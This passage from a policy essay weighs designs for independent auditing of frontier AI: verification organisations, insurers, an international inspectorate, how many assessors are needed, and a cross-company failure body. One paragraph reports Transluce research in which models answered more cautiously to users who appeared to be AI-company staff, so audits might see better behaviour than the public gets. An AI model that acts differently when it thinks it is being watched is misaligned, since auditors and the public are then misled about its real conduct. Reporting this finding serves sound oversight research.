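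Auditors may also grow too close to the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that auditors with a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. So the conversations auditors learn most from are also the most likely to make them lenient. An audit firm could reduce this problem by having one team gather evidence inside the company and another, which never visits, reach the conclusions.

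There is also a technical reason to keep some testers outside AI companies. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously to users who appeared to be AI company employees. A model might therefore treat an auditor using a company account as an employee and behave slightly better than it does with the public.

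### Independent verification organisations

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body that certifies AI under a state licence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out the model it has spent two years developing. Under this model, the government decides what outcomes count as safe, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers whose systems pass gain public trust and "legal clarity". The idea is close to the "regulatory markets" of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who opened a workshop on IVOs described in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

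An IVO's certificate differs from an ordinary audit mainly in its legal benefit, which can reduce compensation for those harmed. For example, a hospital that suffers $10 million of damage from an uncertified model might have a 60% chance of winning full compensation in court. If certification cuts that chance to 20%, the hospital's expected compensation falls from $6 million to $2 million, and its expected uncompensated loss doubles from $4 million to $8 million. Certification would then have to prevent at least half of such accidents to leave hospitals no worse off. CDT's warning about protecting companies applies most strongly to this design. Its supporters can reply that few developers would volunteer for a strict inspection without some reward.

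Fathom no longer wants participation to be voluntary for catastrophic risks. It would keep the voluntary tier for harms to people and property, and accepts that a competitive market suits this tier better than the compulsory one. This matters because developers in a competitive market can look for the most lenient organisation.

Supporters also disagree about what the state should specify. A method standard might require 10,000 attempts to break a model's safeguards, whereas an outcome standard would state how many attempts may succeed. Fathom prefers outcome standards because they define "safe enough". But if a standard allowed one catastrophic answer in ten million uses, an IVO would need about 30 million trials without a catastrophic answer to verify it, so in practice it would probably rely on a method instead. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is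 still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

American proposals differ most over who could stop a release. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under it, CAISI would license IVOs, which would report dangers to the attorneys general of the United States and participating states, who could then go to court. That month Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors found its risk unacceptable. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that gave the government less power. According to Fathom, OpenAI's blueprint gave the government only an advisory role.

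Several states have begun to try the idea. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot and Virginia ordered a study. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the version the legislature passed also required the state to certify these organisations by January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Registration will improve quality only if applicants must prove they are competent.

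### Insurers

Insurers have driven inspection before. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company insured factory boilers and sent engineers to examine them, because preventing explosions reduced the claims it had to pay. Supporters hope AI insurers would also inspect their customers' systems, charging careful developers less and refusing to cover reckless ones.

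AI insurers are supposed to create demand for inspection, but they need its results to judge catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026), in an argument for compulsory verification, notes that they have no trusted outside evidence for this. Boiler insurers, by contrast, could learn the value of safety from frequent explosions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments could help by quickly settling insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary policies and by requiring frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover.

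Insurers also have no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that costs $100 billion, its policy pays at most $1 billion, and a thorough inspection would halve the chance. The inspection is worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer. The insurer might pay for the inspection if it cost $1 million but not if it cost $20 million, although society would gain in both cases.

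American nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Under the Price–Anderson Act, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute to a shared pool. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar pool for AI developers would raise the amount at stake, but it wouldn't help with harms that rarely lead to claims. A job applicant who never learns that a shared model rejected them won't sue, so an insurer has little reason to look for the fault.

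### An international body

A model released in one country can harm people anywhere, which is the main argument for an international inspectorate. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't close a plant itself.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on inspection itself, because uranium is scarce and physically detectable, while a model is a file that someone can copy. Governments that see frontier models as military assets are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine them. Supporters can answer that inspectors could instead count the specialised chips, which are physical objects made by few manufacturers, and that countries could share test methods and incident reports without opening their laboratories.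 These measures would be useful, but a body limited to counting chips would miss the everyday harms that concern CDT.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a less ambitious option, an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises brokers under government oversight. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It could start quickly because the companies with the models would be founding it, but as founders they might also write the rules for their competitors.

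### How many assessors are needed

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of qualified evaluators, partly because there is no agreed definition of "qualified". The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what "qualified" should mean and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, but many of the signatories may not do independent evaluations themselves.

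Public institutes vary widely in size. Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for AISI's American counterpart. The EU's AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety when its enforcement powers began.

The demand for assessors under current and proposed rules can be roughly estimated by assuming that an EU evaluation of one risk takes four people 20 working days, a company audit takes eight people 80 days, and a full-time assessor works 220 days a year. The draft Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

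| Source of demand | Assessments a year | Person-days each | Full-time assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: 15 developers with three new models each, four risks per model | 180 | 80 | 65 |
| Illinois from 2028: ten developers | 10 | 640 | 29 |
| Great American AI Act draft: four developers, twice a year | 8 | 640 | 23 |

The total is about 118 people, which is tiny compared with the accounting profession. But releases aren't spread evenly over the year, and if a third of the EU evaluations fell in the same month, those alone would need 240 people at once. Assessors also specialize, so an expert in viruses can't fill in for an expert in computer networks. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. And if 300 models passed the EU's threshold, as the Code's lead drafters warned might happen within a few years, their evaluations would require more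 than 430 full-time people.

### Can private auditors grow faster than the state?

Private firms can pay more than governments and hire without civil-service rules, but evidence from other fields on how quickly they build capacity is mixed. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits of online platforms on schedule, but they mainly checked procedures, which accountants already knew how to do. Four years after the EU tightened its requirements for assessing medical devices, only about 20 private bodies had qualified. Private capacity seems to grow much faster when the work resembles something firms already sell. Meanwhile, AISI, a government body, built some of the world's hardest cyber tests within about three years of its founding.

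Private auditors and public institutes also recruit from the same small group. If an audit firm hires ten people from AISI, the number of assessors stays the same, and the state loses people who could have checked the firm's work. Training new assessors increases the total, but it requires steady funding. Tech Policy Press describes the funding of independent assessors as "brittle and unsustainable", with many organisations small enough to become dependent on the developers they examine.

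Forecasts of a huge market are little help in deciding how to divide this work. The European policy institute interface cites an estimate that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. At $1 million each, that would buy 276,000 company audits, so nearly all of the money must be for other work. The institute wants the EU to fund a private market through grants and competitions, and also to expand government testing. Britain is already pursuing both, with government testing at AISI and plans for a private market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

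A government can give private assessors both a legal right of access and classified information, although defenders of public testing argue that only the state can handle either. Only the state can create a legal duty to admit an assessor, but that assessor can be a private firm, as in Illinois. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas, but a government can share secrets with outsiders it has vetted, as the United States does with the private contractors that run its nuclear weapons laboratories. Those outsiders may then be unable to publish their evidence, which would leave the public relying on the government's word.

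A sensible division would have the state compel access and decide what happens after a bad result, while private assessors do most of the routine work. The state would still need its own testers, because a regulator that can't run a difficult test itself will struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Entrenchment and unearned credibility

Some critics think that compulsory assessment would help the companies it is meant to restrain. CDT warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established firms can afford and their challengers can't. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 10% for a start-up with $10 million. Critics also point to who supports such rules. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent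 audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support could be a sign that the rules would shield it from competition, but a company that already pays for careful testing also has an honest reason to want its competitors to do the same.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, varies its requirements with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This protects small companies but could exempt one with a dangerous model. Charging every developer a share of its revenue would be better. At a rate of 0.05%, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay $5,000 a year and a company with $20 billion would pay $10 million, and the fund that collects the fees could audit both. Audits would still take up a larger share of a small company's staff time, and a fee can't prevent large developers from influencing the standards.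 The committee that writes the standards therefore needs to include their competitors and people without a product to sell.

Unearned credibility is harder to deal with, and a legal requirement could make it worse. Many people would discount a report from a contractor the company chose, but a certificate required by law can look like government approval. CDT notes that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass every required test and advertise its models as independently verified even if a hiring tool built on one of them discriminated.

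In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asked who audits the auditors, and claimed to have found a "giant loophole" in a White House deal on AI. Her question is a good one, though her firm provides accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required accreditation. The law could also stop developers from benefiting in court from a certificate that doesn't cover the harm in dispute. For example, a developer that had passed a test for biological weapons would not be able to use the result to defend itself against a lawsuit by a rejected job applicant.

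### A body for failures across companies

Under all five designs, an assessor usually examines one company at a time. As with the hundred hospitals, the separate reports can look the same whether the models fail independently or together. To tell the difference, somebody has to compare the models' answers to the same cases.

Finance has institutions that look for systemic risks. The Financial Stability Board, set up by the G20 countries in 2009, brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to look for dangers that none of them would see alone, but it can't give orders to banks. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue recommendations, and the authorities that receive them must act or explain why they haven't. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research can subpoena data from financial companies.

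A body with the same duty for AI would need five things:

1. A register of the models and versions that hospitals, banks, large employers and other important organisations rely on, including models inside software they buy.
2. Regular tests of all leading models on the same secret cases, with the individual answers kept for comparison.
3. Incident reports from every sector that identify the model and version.
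4. Legal power to obtain data from developers directly and from their customers through existing regulators.
5. A right to a public reply when it makes a recommendation.

Some of an external assessor's recommendations, such as staggering updates, could be cheap to carry out. If a developer sends a faulty update to a hundred hospitals on the same day, all of them may fail. If it sends the update to ten hospitals first and waits a week, the fault may appear while the other ninety can still take their patients. No single hospital can arrange this, and a developer may not know which of its customers would need to cover for one another.

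The financial model fits AI imperfectly. Supervisors can add up banks' losses because they are all measured in money, but harms such as rejected job applications and cancelled operations have no obvious common unit. Banks need licences and keep detailed accounts of what they owe one another, whereas anyone can use an openly available model without telling its developer. In a panic, a central bank can lend to sound banks, but an AI body would have no equivalent unless someone had kept older models or human staff ready to take over.

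Even in finance, regulators struggle to hold one company responsible for a shared danger. In 2014 an American council of regulators designated the insurer MetLife as a threat to financial stability, which would have brought stricter supervision. A federal court overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress. An AI body that told a developer its model had become too widely used would face the same demand for proof and have much less data to meet it. It would do better to start with the register and the common tests, perhaps only in hospitals, and ask for powers over developers once it could show which failures those powers would prevent.
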